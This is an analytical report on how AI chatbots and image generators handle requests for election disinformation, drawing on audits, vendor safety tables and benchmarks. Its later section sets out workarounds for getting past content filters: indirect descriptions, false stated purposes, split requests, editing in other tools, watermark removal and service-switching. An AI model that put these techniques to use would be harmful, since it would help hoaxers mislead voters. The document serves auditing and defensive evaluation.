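Ahmed and Doyle's title for these results, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, overstates the finding. Meta AI's executive order is the only clear new case of compliance among these examples, and that one changed response could be partly due to chance. Gemini was already making fakes in the spring. Its fakes are now more dangerous because they are more realistic and lack a label, but that does not mean Gemini refuses fewer requests.

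ChatGPT's improvement is better supported, since the cartoons appeared consistently and match the rule OpenAI announced on October 20. The retest was published two days later, so the new behaviour may have begun shortly before the announcement. However, the August study included many examples of the fakes, and Norden said the centre contacted all the major AI companies on the day the study came out. OpenAI could therefore have tested its new safeguard on the same scenes that the researchers later retried. The retest is good evidence that ChatGPT now handles familiar fraud scenes, but weaker evidence that it would handle unpublished ones.

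### Rebutting a falsehood and writing one

On the face of it, the study shows that text safeguards are far ahead of image safeguards. But the text test asked chatbots to judge a claim, while the image test asked generators to produce evidence for it. These are different tasks in either medium. When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic, most of the chatbots got it wrong, so their good judgement about claims did not carry over to pictures. Sorting the results by task as well as medium gives a more mixed picture:

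| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether something is true or authentic | All six chatbots rejected recurring election myths | Most chatbots misjudged AI-generated fakes |
| Producing false material on request | Varies widely by product and subject | All six generators produced convincing fakes |

Other research also suggests that chatbots are fairly good at rebutting falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a mid-July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard, based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The two organisations wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. Six popular chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions and, on average, debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic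 monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

This result is lower than the Brennan Center's for at least two reasons. The stories were at most a few months old, so fewer people had written rebuttals. NPR also set a high standard, requiring a reply to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, which a fake video attributed to the magazine *Le Point*. Its reply repeated the attribution and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that many of the supposed failures gave readers useful context. Even by NPR's standard, the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

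Both experiments simulate a user looking for an answer, but a hoaxer would ask for an article. Schlicht's 2024 test and NewsGuard's later test of voice assistants both found that chatbots would write up some claims they had rejected when questioned. These two tests changed only the task, so they are fairer comparisons than one between a chatbot's answers and an image generator's pictures.

*AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (Sood, 2026) reported on an investigation in August which found that the biggest chatbots could still generate convincing fake news articles, and that ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate. In October, OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets had already published the articles. A request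 for a news story by a named reporter looks like ordinary copywriting, so this operation may have been easier to detect from an account's pattern of activity than from any one request.

However, text generators can refuse to write falsehoods. Modi (2026) tested six consumer chatbots with requests for health disinformation. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of request, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini were substantially vulnerable. ChatGPT thus tied for best in this test but did worst in a test of fake news articles. The requests and model versions may have differed between the two tests, but the contrast makes it hard to call ChatGPT simply good or bad at refusing to write falsehoods. Developers may train it harder against false health claims because these can injure someone directly and doctors can check them against settled evidence, neither of which is true of an invented story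 about a county clerk.

A stricter comparison of text and image safeguards would ask the same product to judge whether a false claim is true, write a news story about it, and generate a photograph of it. Schlicht compared the first two tasks, and the Brennan Center compared the first and third. On the evidence so far, chatbots are much better at rejecting election myths than image generators are at refusing to illustrate them. It is much less certain that chatbots are also better at refusing to write news stories about those myths.

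### Why text may do better

A question about an election myth contains the claim in words, so the chatbot has a specific claim to assess, but a picture's claim may appear only in a caption added later. This is consistent with Meta's tests of Llama Guard, in which the classifier did well on written election claims.

Chatbots can also draw on years of rebuttals by journalists, courts and election officials to the standard claims about voting machines and mail ballots, either from training data or through a search. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about work in which AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers have also found that including fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers.

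Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, observed something similar in August 2026. Several models gave wrong answers about a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair and a falsely captioned video of the Green Party. After the charity published its fact-checks, every model that had been wrong gave a correct answer. Full Fact has an interest in showing that fact-checks work, and OpenAI objected that the charity had tested its models through the developer interface instead of ChatGPT. But the same models changed their answers within a short time, as one would expect if they were relying on published corrections. On other claims, Grok and a Gemini model cited the fact-checks directly, which suggests they found them by searching.

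This protection is weakest when a claim is new, because each accusation against a candidate needs its own rebuttal, which someone first has to research and publish. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online falsely accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

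Norden is more hopeful about claims of fraud. He expects the myths of 2026 to resemble those of earlier years, such as claims that officials stuffed ballot boxes or that new ballots turned up after the polls closed. A chatbot with access to rebuttals of those claims can explain why a similar one is unlikely, even if it cannot establish what happened in a particular county on election night. If he is right, text safeguards should work better against falsehoods about voting than against falsehoods about candidates.

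Neither explanation accounts for the fake memos, because they stated their claims in words and those claims were old. ChatGPT rejected stories of mass fraud when the researchers asked about them, but its fast version still helped turn a labelled joke into a realistic government document about a cover-up of fraud. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) reported in December that ChatGPT's new image generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with headlines that explicitly stated falsehoods about European leaders.

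A product that can identify a false claim therefore still needs a rule for refusing or altering requests to illustrate it, and a system that applies the rule to the image tool. OpenAI's cartoons support this interpretation, because the company announced a change to how ChatGPT draws election scenes, not to its information about elections.

### How OpenAI's weak spot moved

OpenAI's image tools have a puzzling record. In October 2026 the Brennan Center found that ChatGPT had become stricter about creating fake scenes of election fraud, while NewsGuard found that OpenAI's new generator made false, disparaging images of midterm candidates 80% of the time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) had found nearly the reverse.

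| Test | OpenAI product | Pictures of politicians | Pictures of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, February 2024 | ChatGPT Plus | None of 20 produced | 11 of 20 produced, all after rewording |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, second test, 2024 | ChatGPT | About 3% failure rate | Not reported |
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | DALL·E 3 | None of 10 requests with a prominent name produced | The only request refused |
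| Tow Center, October 2025 | ChatGPT | About half of 15 public figures allowed, at a protest | Not tested |
| Brennan Center, spring 2026 | ChatGPT | Not reported | Occasional realistic fakes |
| Brennan Center, October 2026 | ChatGPT, probably Images 2.5 | Not reported | Cartoons |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | Probably Images 2.5 | 80% produced | Not reported |

The second test in the table came from the same group as the first and used requests about Biden, Trump and three European leaders. OpenAI's ban on pictures of candidates worked much better than Midjourney's safeguards. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that ChatGPT failed in about 3% of cases, compared with 40% for Midjourney. Midjourney failed in half of the tests that involved Biden and Trump, although it had announced in March that it would block pictures of both.

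The Brennan Center and NewsGuard probably both tested Images 2.5, so different model versions are unlikely to explain their conflicting results of October 2026. The Brennan Center did its retest in October, and NewsGuard's report on the "new" generator was online by October 28, a week before Images 2.6 came out. The two organisations may, however, have used different modes or settings.

The timing of NewsGuard's October requests should have made little difference to its results. If it ran them before the cartoon rule took effect, it tested ChatGPT without the safeguard that the Brennan Center observed, but that rule covers election scenes, not candidates' faces. The fake front pages that NewsGuard reported in December, more than six weeks after the announcement, also suggest that ChatGPT still allowed a lot of false material about politicians.

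The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of fake images. OpenAI dropped its ban on depicting candidates in March 2025, but restricted realistic election scenes in October 2026. In each period, ChatGPT was strictest where OpenAI had a specific rule about what the image showed.

The evidence for a reversal is stronger for candidates than for voting scenes. Three tests in 2024 found that OpenAI's tools almost never made misleading pictures of politicians. Two years later the rate was 80%, which is a very large change even allowing for the different requests. The evidence on voting scenes comes mainly from one test in February 2024, in which ChatGPT made no realistic images until the researchers reworded their requests. In August 2024, NewsGuard found DALL·E 3 fairly strict even when a request named nobody, but only one of NewsGuard's requests concerned voting. ChatGPT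 was probably stricter about ballots throughout 2024 than it was about candidates in 2026.

The reversal also suggests that the political gap is not mainly technical. Ballot scenes have no name or famous face to detect, yet in October 2026 OpenAI restricted fakes of them more successfully than fakes of candidates. The company has shown at different times that it can restrict each kind, so it could probably restrict both at once. The main obstacle is the burden on legitimate users, which led it to drop the rule on candidates.

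## Systematic measurements of what gets blocked

Testing whether political filters are weaker than others requires results for several categories from the same product. OpenAI publishes some of these results, and academic researchers have built benchmarks, large fixed sets of requests that they can send to many models and score the same way.

### OpenAI's results by category

To test Sora 2, OpenAI gathered thousands of prompts from testers who were trying to get forbidden videos. It ran them through a version of the model that does not refuse requests, graded the results, and measured how well the filters separated unsafe videos from harmless ones.

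| Category | Unsafe material stopped | Harmless material wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content using someone's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The filters did about as well on unsafe political material as on the other five categories. All six scores are within five points of each other, and OpenAI does not say how many videos each category contained, so their order may mean little.

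But the system card discusses deception as a separate risk from persuasion and gives no score for it. NewsGuard's Sora results a few weeks later would be very unlikely if the filters stopped 95.5% of news hoaxes, so the filters presumably didn't treat most of the hoaxes NewsGuard tested as political persuasion.

OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 also have a "Political" category. The company published only percentages, so the counts below are the smallest whole numbers that fit them. The counts cover one of the two models behind the product.

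| Category | Prompts | Image judged safe | Blocked | Unsafe image released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 193 | 20 | 172 | 1 |
| Violence or gore | 467 | 388 | 76 | 3 |
| Political | 282 | 255 | 26 | 1 |

Only one political image and three violent images were unsafe, which is too few to rank the two categories. The larger difference is between political and sexual prompts. OpenAI designed every prompt to produce a violation, but its automated grader classified the resulting image as safe for nine in ten political prompts, compared with one in ten sexual prompts.

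Perhaps the model often toned down the political requests, or perhaps the grader passed pictures that would mislead people once someone added a caption. In NewsGuard's October test, probably of the same generator, the generator usually illustrated false claims about midterm candidates, which suggests that the grader's standard is at least part of the explanation. Some of those images might also belong under "Other", where OpenAI puts fabricated depictions of real people. That category had an unsafe release rate of 1.6%, nearly five times the political rate, but it also covers religious satire and attempts to trick the filters.

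### Pornography against everything else

Academic researchers have compared filters more openly on open-weight models, where they can switch each filter on and off. For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compiled 6,432 prompts in 14 categories and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old image model, with different filters attached. The table shows how many prompts in five of those categories still produced a risky image.

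| Filter | Explicit pornography | Weapons and conflict | Blood | Political figures | Political metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 84.6% | 67.6% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| List of banned words | 2.1% | 22.2% | 11.6% | 17.8% | 18.9% |
| Text classifier | 1.3% | 11.0% | 26.1% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| Image classifier for nudity | 17.2% | 81.6% | 67.0% | 91.2% | 88.3% |
| Broader image classifier (Q16) | 83.4% | 36.5% | 18.0% | 75.7% | 59.5% |
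| All four together | 0.0% | 18.1% | 11.2% | 17.7% | 14.7% |

With all four filters running, no explicit pornography got through, while violent and political images got through at similar rates. On its own, Q16 stopped most of the bloody images but few of the political figures, and the nudity classifier had almost no effect on either. How well a filter handles politics compared with violence therefore depends heavily on what its developers built it to detect.

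These results have two weaknesses as evidence about deception. The political prompts are for pictures of recognisable politicians and political symbolism, which the researchers class as sensitive because they cause controversy, even if no one could mistake the picture for a real event. The researchers also wrote the list of banned words to fit their own categories and tested no harmless requests, so a list that blocked every mention of a president would score very well even though it would make the tool useless to a newspaper.

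Zhang and colleagues found the same split in models with no filter attached. PixArt, another open-weight model, produced risky images for 21% of the explicit pornography prompts, 83% of those for political figures and over 90% of those for weapons or blood. They infer that its developers had suppressed pornography inside the model and neglected other risks. One would expect this given the commercial and legal pressures on companies, but the gap is between pornography and everything else, including violence as well as politics.

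### Ordinary pictures with a harmful use

Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover current commercial generators. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 669 requests for pictures that are dangerous because of how someone could use them, such as a diagram that makes a hazardous procedure easier to follow or a fabricated record that supports a lie. The requests fall into ten areas, including physical violence, sexual exploitation, hate and disinformation.

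Eleven generators refused an average of 2.45% of these requests. GPT Image 2, the strictest, refused 5.4%, and Google's Nano Banana Pro refused 2.5%. Rates this low limit how much refusals could differ between subjects. If the ten areas were the same size and every refusal fell into one of them, the generators would have refused only about a quarter of the requests in that area. The generators evidently also accepted requests with a violent or sexual purpose, as long as the picture itself did not have to be graphic.

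Zhu and colleagues then tested classifiers that developers use as filters on 500 of the harmful images and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds. Llama Guard 4 caught 14.6% of the harmful images when given only the image and 43.0% when also given the prompt. The best specialised classifier caught 44.0%. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when asked whether an image broke a general safety policy. It caught 90.8% when a program sent it separate questions about the image's content, its potential harm, how the picture supported that harm, and whether any context made it harmless.

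Changing the questions alone produced that large improvement, and the method wrongly flagged none of the 200 harmless images. With a sample of that size, however, the true error rate could still be nearly 2%, which would mean many false blocks for each hoax stopped because hoaxes are so rare. The harmful images were also limited to ones that human reviewers had confirmed, and a wordless photograph of ballots in a dumpster might not have met that standard.

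In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) requested pictures presenting 1,000 false claims as true, 100 on each of ten subjects. They requested each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a television report, a phone alert and a documentary photograph. An automated grader scored each picture from 1 to 5 on how convincingly it presented the claim as true, and only a 5 counted as a success.

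| Subject of the false claim | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Grok Imagen 2.0 | Seedream 5.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 72.8% | 63.3% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| Crime | 73.8% | 53.8% | 94.7% | 75.7% |
| Military operations | 77.7% | 50.0% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| All ten subjects | 77.0% | 55.8% | 89.4% | 73.2% |

The four generators illustrated false claims about voting at close to the average rate, and roughly as often as false claims about crimes and wars. The table therefore gives no sign of a special safeguard or weakness for elections. Overall, the generators illustrated economic claims most often and claims about education least often, which is hard to explain by any company's published rules.

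The effective samples are smaller than the number of pictures suggests, because ten pictures of one claim are not ten independent tests. Nano Banana 2's percentages also match 446 successes in 799 attempts, although the benchmark has 10,000 prompts. If that count is right, its election score comes from 50 successes in 79 attempts, with a 95% range of 52% to 73%, which overlaps with the range for crime (43% to 64%).

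Format mattered far more than subject. GPT-Image-2 succeeded with 92% of the newspaper pages but only 24% of the documentary photographs, and Nano Banana 2 and Seedream also did worst on photographs. Ye and colleagues attribute this to stronger safeguards for photographs. A simpler explanation is that a photograph has no headline to state the claim, which makes a perfect score hard to reach. GPT-Image-2's photographs averaged 3.99 out of 5, so many were probably near misses. A hoaxer could state the missing claim in a caption, so the benchmark understates how useful such photographs would be.

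When asked directly, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim in the benchmark as false. Ye and colleagues then instructed the models to check the claim first and refuse if it was false or unverifiable. With this instruction, GPT-Image-2 failed to produce a fully convincing picture in 76% of attempts, up from 23% without it. Nano Banana 2's figure rose from 44% to 93%, but Grok's rose only from 11% to 36%. The best of six existing filters that the researchers tried on GPT-Image-2's output caught only 31%, and a classifier for sexual text caught 2%.

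The benchmark contains only false claims, so it doesn't measure how often the instruction would block legitimate requests. In a separate check, the models correctly accepted 93% to 99% of true claims. A refusal rule based on those judgements might block a few percent of accurate requests, and probably more when the news was too recent for the model to verify.

### Violent and hateful scenes that got through

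Filters for violence also fail in ordinary use. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), an Australian university newsletter on misinformation, cited a Guardian report in which researchers called Sora 2's safeguards "not real". They had made videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, although Sora's terms banned content promoting violence. A civil rights group had also documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips, and users were sharing ways around the limits on sexual content.

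Examples like these are consistent with OpenAI's finding that its filters stopped 95% of violent material. At that rate, 5,000 of every 100,000 attempts at violent videos would get through, enough for a newspaper to find some. But the examples do undermine the idea that filters have solved the problem of violence and only struggle with politics. A realistic video of a mass shooting that never happened is also a hoax, so the same clip can get past both the violence filter and whatever protects against deception.

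Open-weight models perform worse. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes turning ordinary news captions into unsafe prompts and sending them to five such models. The models produced unsafe content for 46.0% of the hate speech prompts and for 34.5% of the self-harm prompts, where it was mostly graphic violence. Hobbyists had altered some of the five models to avoid restrictions, so these rates are a poor guide to ChatGPT or Gemini. But they illustrate that a generator with weak filters on one subject usually has weak filters on others.

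### The same 400 prompts for 18 weeks

Each of these measurements describes a product at a particular time. The longest repeated test dates from the 2024 US election, when Greene and colleagues sent the same prompts every week to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, a less studied service aimed at artists. OpenAI has since replaced the model and dropped the ban on candidates, so the block rates are out of date, but they are still the best evidence on how consistent a political filter is over time.

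To make their requests resemble real political news, the researchers collected headlines from 31 news sites of high and low quality and chose 25 for each of eight politicians. If a possible Democratic running mate had too few headlines, they put his name into ones about Kamala Harris. All 25 of Tim Walz's headlines were made this way. GPT-4o turned each headline into a description of a photograph, then wrote a second version with slightly different wording. This produced 400 prompts, and 7,200 requests to each service over the 18 weeks.

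OpenAI blocked 17.0% of the requests, Stability AI blocked 14.8% and StarryAI blocked none. Despite their similar averages, OpenAI and Stability AI behaved very differently. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, then suddenly began blocking about 64% of the prompts, and returned to its old behaviour two weeks after the election. During that period it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. The researchers found no clear change in Stability AI's published policy. Two accurate audits of the tool a week apart in October could therefore have reached opposite conclusions.

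OpenAI's overall rate was steadier, usually between 15% and 20%, but the prompts it blocked kept changing. It blocked most of these prompts in fewer than half of the weeks. When it blocked at least one of the two wordings of a headline, it blocked both only about a quarter of the time, whereas Stability AI did so 96% of the time. The researchers think OpenAI's automatic rewriting was the likely cause.

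The two services also blocked mostly different pictures. Of the requests that at least one service blocked, about 10% were blocked by both. Random blocking at each service's actual rate would have produced an overlap of about 9%, so a user could infer almost nothing from one service's block about whether the other would block the same request.

Only three prompts were blocked every week. OpenAI always blocked a request for a picture of Harris staging a coup against Joe Biden. Stability AI always blocked two prompts that mentioned sex, one about a senator's daughter deleting posts about "drugs and sex" and the other about an accusation of covering up sexual harassment. Stability AI may have blocked these because of their sexual vocabulary, though three prompts can't prove much.

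No comparable weekly series appears to exist for the products of 2026. The Brennan Center's retest comes closest, but it has only two dates.

### Blocks of harmless political requests

OpenAI's 17% is closer to a false-block rate than to a success rate, because Greene and colleagues were not trying to make hoaxes. One of their prompts asked for a photograph of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, looking thoughtful in an office. Most people would consider that harmless, but OpenAI's rules at the time prohibited realistic photographs of any candidate, so whether blocking such a request is a mistake depends partly on whether one accepts that rule.

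In spring 2024, Kayser-Bril and his colleagues tested harmless requests more directly. They wrote four prompts about politicians, such as one about giving a speech to a crowd, and ran them in English and German for every candidate of Germany's main democratic parties in the European elections. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E failed to produce only 40 images, roughly 0.5% of the 8,700 in the full experiment. Almost all of those failures came from German prompts, and the researchers could not determine why.

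A count of refusals understates how restrictive these filters were, because it misses requests that were altered instead of refused. DALL·E, for instance, changed a request for Hannah Neumann giving a speech into one for "a blonde female politician". Several candidates who saw the results were relieved that none was a realistic deepfake of them, but a volunteer who needed a picture of Neumann for a leaflet would have received a picture of a stranger. Midjourney refused every prompt containing "Trump", including prompts about other people with that name.

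The most recent figure for false blocks of political material is 1.3%, from OpenAI's Sora tests. OpenAI measured it on harmless videos that came out of testers' attempts to break the rules, so the rate for ordinary requests, such as a civics teacher's, might be higher or lower.

### Designing a matched comparison

No study has yet tested matched violent and deceptive requests on the same consumer product. OpenAI tested both subjects on one system, but its violent and political prompts differ in more than subject. Ye and colleagues varied the subject and kept the format constant, but they requested only falsehoods, so they had no violent but non-deceptive pictures for comparison.

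A better design would start from an ordinary scene, such as a poll worker carrying a ballot box, and vary one thing at a time. The violent version would show someone beating the worker, and the deceptive version would add a news banner with the false claim that the worker stole the ballots. Some deceptive versions should leave out the banner and rely on a caption added later, because filters have much less to detect in those pictures. The researchers would also have to check that the company's rules forbid what they are asking for, so that they don't count permitted pictures as failures.

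There is no common scale for how bad a beating and a false accusation are, but an audit can compare the block rate for each kind of scene with the rate for ordinary scenes. If a tool blocks 5% of ordinary scenes, 65% of violent ones and 25% of deceptive ones, violence adds 60 percentage points to the block rate and deception adds 20. The rate for ordinary scenes also shows how often the tool blocks harmless content, which most audits leave out.

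Scorers should record whether the tool refused, blocked, altered or fulfilled each request, because a tool may return a cartoon or a picture of an unnamed stranger, which is neither a refusal nor a success. Where possible, scorers should not know which tool made each picture. The 2024 results are a good reason to send each request several times and to repeat the test on different dates, including the weeks before an election.

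For the analysis, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which OpenAI used to compare its new image models with an older one on the same prompts. It ignores every pair in which both requests passed or both failed and looks only at the disagreements:

test value = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the deceptive request passed and the violent one did not, and c is the number in which the reverse happened. If 200 pairs gave b = 50 and c = 30, the value would be (50 − 30)² ÷ (50 + 30) = 5. If the tool treated the two kinds of request alike, a value above 3.84 would occur less than one time in 20, so a value of 5 would be fairly good evidence of a gap.

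About 80 pairs would be enough to detect a difference between 80% and 60%, but detecting one between 80% and 70% equally reliably would take about 300 if the results within a pair were unrelated. Good matching reduces that number because closely related requests tend to pass or fail together. If only 20% of pairs gave different results, about 155 pairs would be enough.

A study with 300 scenes, three versions of each, three attempts per version and six tools would need 16,200 requests. Greene and colleagues sent 21,600 in 2024, but they used developer interfaces, where a program can submit the requests. Some refusals that ordinary users see come from the chatbot that passes requests to the image model, so a study of ChatGPT or Gemini would have to submit at least part of its sample through the consumer app, which is slower and more expensive.

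## How users get around filters and how much effort it takes

When a tool refuses a request, the user can reword it, generate a permitted picture and edit it afterwards, or switch to a different service. These workarounds take very different amounts of effort, and most get past only some of the filtering stages.

| Workaround | What it gets past | What could still stop it | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
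| Indirect reference instead of a name | A prompt filter that looks for names | A check for known faces in the finished picture | One reworded request |
| Harmless stated purpose | The chatbot's trained refusal | The output classifier, account review | One added sentence |
| Request divided into innocent parts | Any check that reads one message at a time | A filter that reads the whole conversation | Several messages |
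| Later editing in another tool | The first provider's output classifier | The second tool's filters, if it has any | A few minutes and a second product |
| More permissive service | Every filter at the stricter provider | The other service's own filters | A new account |
| Open-weight model | Every provider's filters | Restrictions trained into the model, which a skilled user may be able to remove | Suitable hardware and some technical skill |

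Users can get past a filter that relies on the wording of a prompt by referring to a person indirectly. This was unreliable on Sora even in October 2025. Rubinson and Chomnalez obtained a lookalike of Volodymyr Zelensky by describing him, but Sora blocked similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. A filter that checks the finished picture doesn't have to anticipate every description, but it does have to recognise the face, which is much easier for a president than for a county clerk.

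A user can give a false purpose for a request with almost no effort, and honest film-makers and teachers describe their requests in the same way. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's first test, in February 2024, one reworded request gave an innocent explanation for a menacing group outside a polling place, and ChatGPT drew the scene. The explanation was only in the request, so anyone who saw the picture alone would still have seen a threat to voters.

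When a user splits a request across several messages, no single message describes the finished hoax. For example, asking a chatbot to remove a label is harmless in itself, but not when the label is the only thing marking a government memo as fictional. Similarly, when a user edits a picture in a second company's tool, neither company has the picture's full history.

Users can also edit out the visible label on a finished file. Rubinson and Chomnalez removed Sora's watermark with a free online tool in about four minutes, which left some blur where the mark had been. Invisible watermarks should be harder to remove. OpenAI says the one it now uses for images can survive screenshots and other changes.

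Users can get around a filter by switching services, which takes no clever wording. In August 2024, Michigan Public reported that ChatGPT Plus had refused a request for a picture of ballot-box stuffing, citing election fraud, while Grok had fulfilled the same request. Figures Greene and colleagues collected that autumn imply that, of the requests sent to both OpenAI and Stability AI in the same week, only about 3% were blocked by both. Someone who tried both services would therefore rarely have been refused twice, though OpenAI's rewriting of prompts would often have replaced the politician with a stranger.

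### Midjourney's ban on pictures of Biden and Trump

When Midjourney announced a ban on pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024, its chief executive, David Holz, said he did not want to spend all his time "trying to police political speech", according to PBS. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) reported in June on how well the ban worked. The group had asked Midjourney and ChatGPT for misleading pictures of Biden, Trump and the European politicians Olaf Scholz, Donald Tusk, Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen.

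Midjourney failed in 50% of the tests involving Biden and Trump and in 40% of all tests, compared with 3.3% for ChatGPT. A much stricter filter was therefore possible at the time. Midjourney's pictures included Biden under arrest and Macron in hospital.

Testers sometimes got past Midjourney's ban with very little effort. They described the politicians' appearance or, in some cases, changed the punctuation of a prompt that Midjourney had just blocked. The punctuation trick suggests that part of the filter compared prompts with fixed text, which a developer can fix fairly easily. Descriptions are harder to block because users can describe a president in so many ways.

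The average of 40% also means that Midjourney failed more often on Biden and Trump, whom the announced ban covered, than on the four European politicians, whom it did not cover. The model may have drawn Biden and Trump more convincingly, but the comparison does not suggest that the ban made them harder to fake than other politicians.

The ban also blocked harmless requests. When GZERO Media asked for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands, Midjourney refused. It could therefore have refused a newspaper that wanted to illustrate a debate, while a hoaxer with a little patience could still get a fake image of an arrest.

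In August 2024, Midjourney refused all ten of NewsGuard's requests that contained a prominent name. Midjourney may have tightened its filter since the spring, but the results of the two tests could also fit a filter that blocks most names and misses many descriptions, because NewsGuard reported no retries in that comparison.

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still forbid images meant to support political campaigns or influence an election. They also ban disinformation, deception and "inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures", but don't single out any politician. Midjourney automatically blocks some text and uploaded images, and warns users that a request may break the rules even if it isn't blocked. Moderators can warn or suspend users, and anyone who tries to misuse the image editor risks a ban without a refund.

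### What repeated attempts add

Effort can be measured by the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to four filters of different strictness.

| Chance of success per attempt | Within 3 attempts | Within 10 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
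|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 59 |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 14 |
| 55% | 91% | Over 99.9% | 4 |

Sora typically made a video in under five minutes. At that speed, four attempts would take at most about 20 minutes and 59 could take almost five hours, although refusals probably arrive faster than videos. A hoaxer can still need an afternoon to get past a filter that lets through one attempt in 20.

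The 55% row matches Sora's success rate on the first attempt in NewsGuard's test. If attempts had been independent, Sora should have made videos for about 91% of the claims within three attempts, or roughly 18 of the 20. NewsGuard got videos for 16, or 80%.

When Sora refused a claim, NewsGuard's analysts either asked for a news report on it or removed words likely to trigger the filter. These rewordings worked for five of the nine refused claims, the share expected if each of two retries had a one-in-three chance of success (1 − (2/3)² = 5/9). Each retry was therefore less likely to succeed than an original request, even though the analysts had written the retries to get past the filter. This suggests that Sora blocked some claims consistently.

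A simple model can account for both results. Suppose Sora always blocked 17% of claims and, for the rest, allowed each attempt 66% of the time. It would then make videos for 55% of claims on the first attempt and 80% within three. The total would never exceed 83%, however many times a user retried.

The model uses two adjustable numbers to match two results, so its good fit is weak evidence. With 20 claims, independent attempts would also produce 16 or fewer successes about one time in ten. Sora may have had consistent blocks on a few subjects, but a larger test would have to confirm it.

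### Failures that needed no workaround

For several of the audited tools, workarounds explain only a small part of the failure rate. If OpenAI had blocked every reworded prompt, Sora's failure rate would have fallen only from 80% to 55%. Google's Nano Banana Pro never refused a request from Chomnalez and Rubinson, so better defences against workarounds would not have changed its failure rate.

ChatGPT's filter, by contrast, failed only on reworded requests in February 2024. A company whose generator fulfils plain requests for hoaxes should therefore restrict those first, then address disguised ones.

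### How providers respond

Providers can fix a known weakness quickly. The description that had produced a Zelensky lookalike on Sora no longer worked five days later, before NewsGuard had published its findings. OpenAI had probably changed the filter.

Google acted even faster in July 2026, after it added an image generator to Google Earth that could make realistic but false pictures of real places. The OECD's *Google Withdraws AI Image Generator from Google Earth After Misinformation Concerns* (2026) reports that people misused the feature within a day. Google withdrew it and promised stricter safeguards. This stopped every workaround within Google Earth, but it also stopped every legitimate use, and Google's image models remained available elsewhere.

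Fixes vary in how much they cover. Blocking one description of Zelensky leaves all the other descriptions available. OpenAI's October 2026 change to election scenes covered much more, because it altered the style of a whole class of pictures.

A filter that checks the whole conversation can stop many requests that users split into innocent-looking steps, because it can connect an edit with an earlier message in which the user explained the plan. If the user uploads the unfinished picture to a new conversation, a filter that checks the picture and the instruction together may still recognise what the edit would produce. If the user finishes the picture in another company's product, the first company's filter cannot block the remaining edits.

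Account bans make it harder to keep retrying. OpenAI says it restricts or terminates access when it finds people using its tools to interfere with elections, and that its rules apply even to cartoon images. In a hypothetical case, a provider bans an account after ten failed attempts to make a political hoax image. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a hoaxer has a 40% chance of getting the image before the ban and will need two or three accounts on average. If each attempt has a 55% chance, the hoaxer will almost certainly get the image before being banned. Bans are therefore most useful alongside a filter that already blocks most attempts.

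A provider that bans people automatically will sometimes ban legitimate users, because a cartoonist who keeps rewording a blocked joke leaves much the same record as someone making a hoax. Human review can reduce these mistakes, but it takes time.

### The limit set by open-weight models

No provider can apply these measures to a model running on someone else's computer. Greene and colleagues note that open image models either lack safeguards or have ones that users can easily remove. Stricter filters at OpenAI and Google can make hoaxes less convenient to produce, but they cannot stop someone with the skill and equipment to run an open model.

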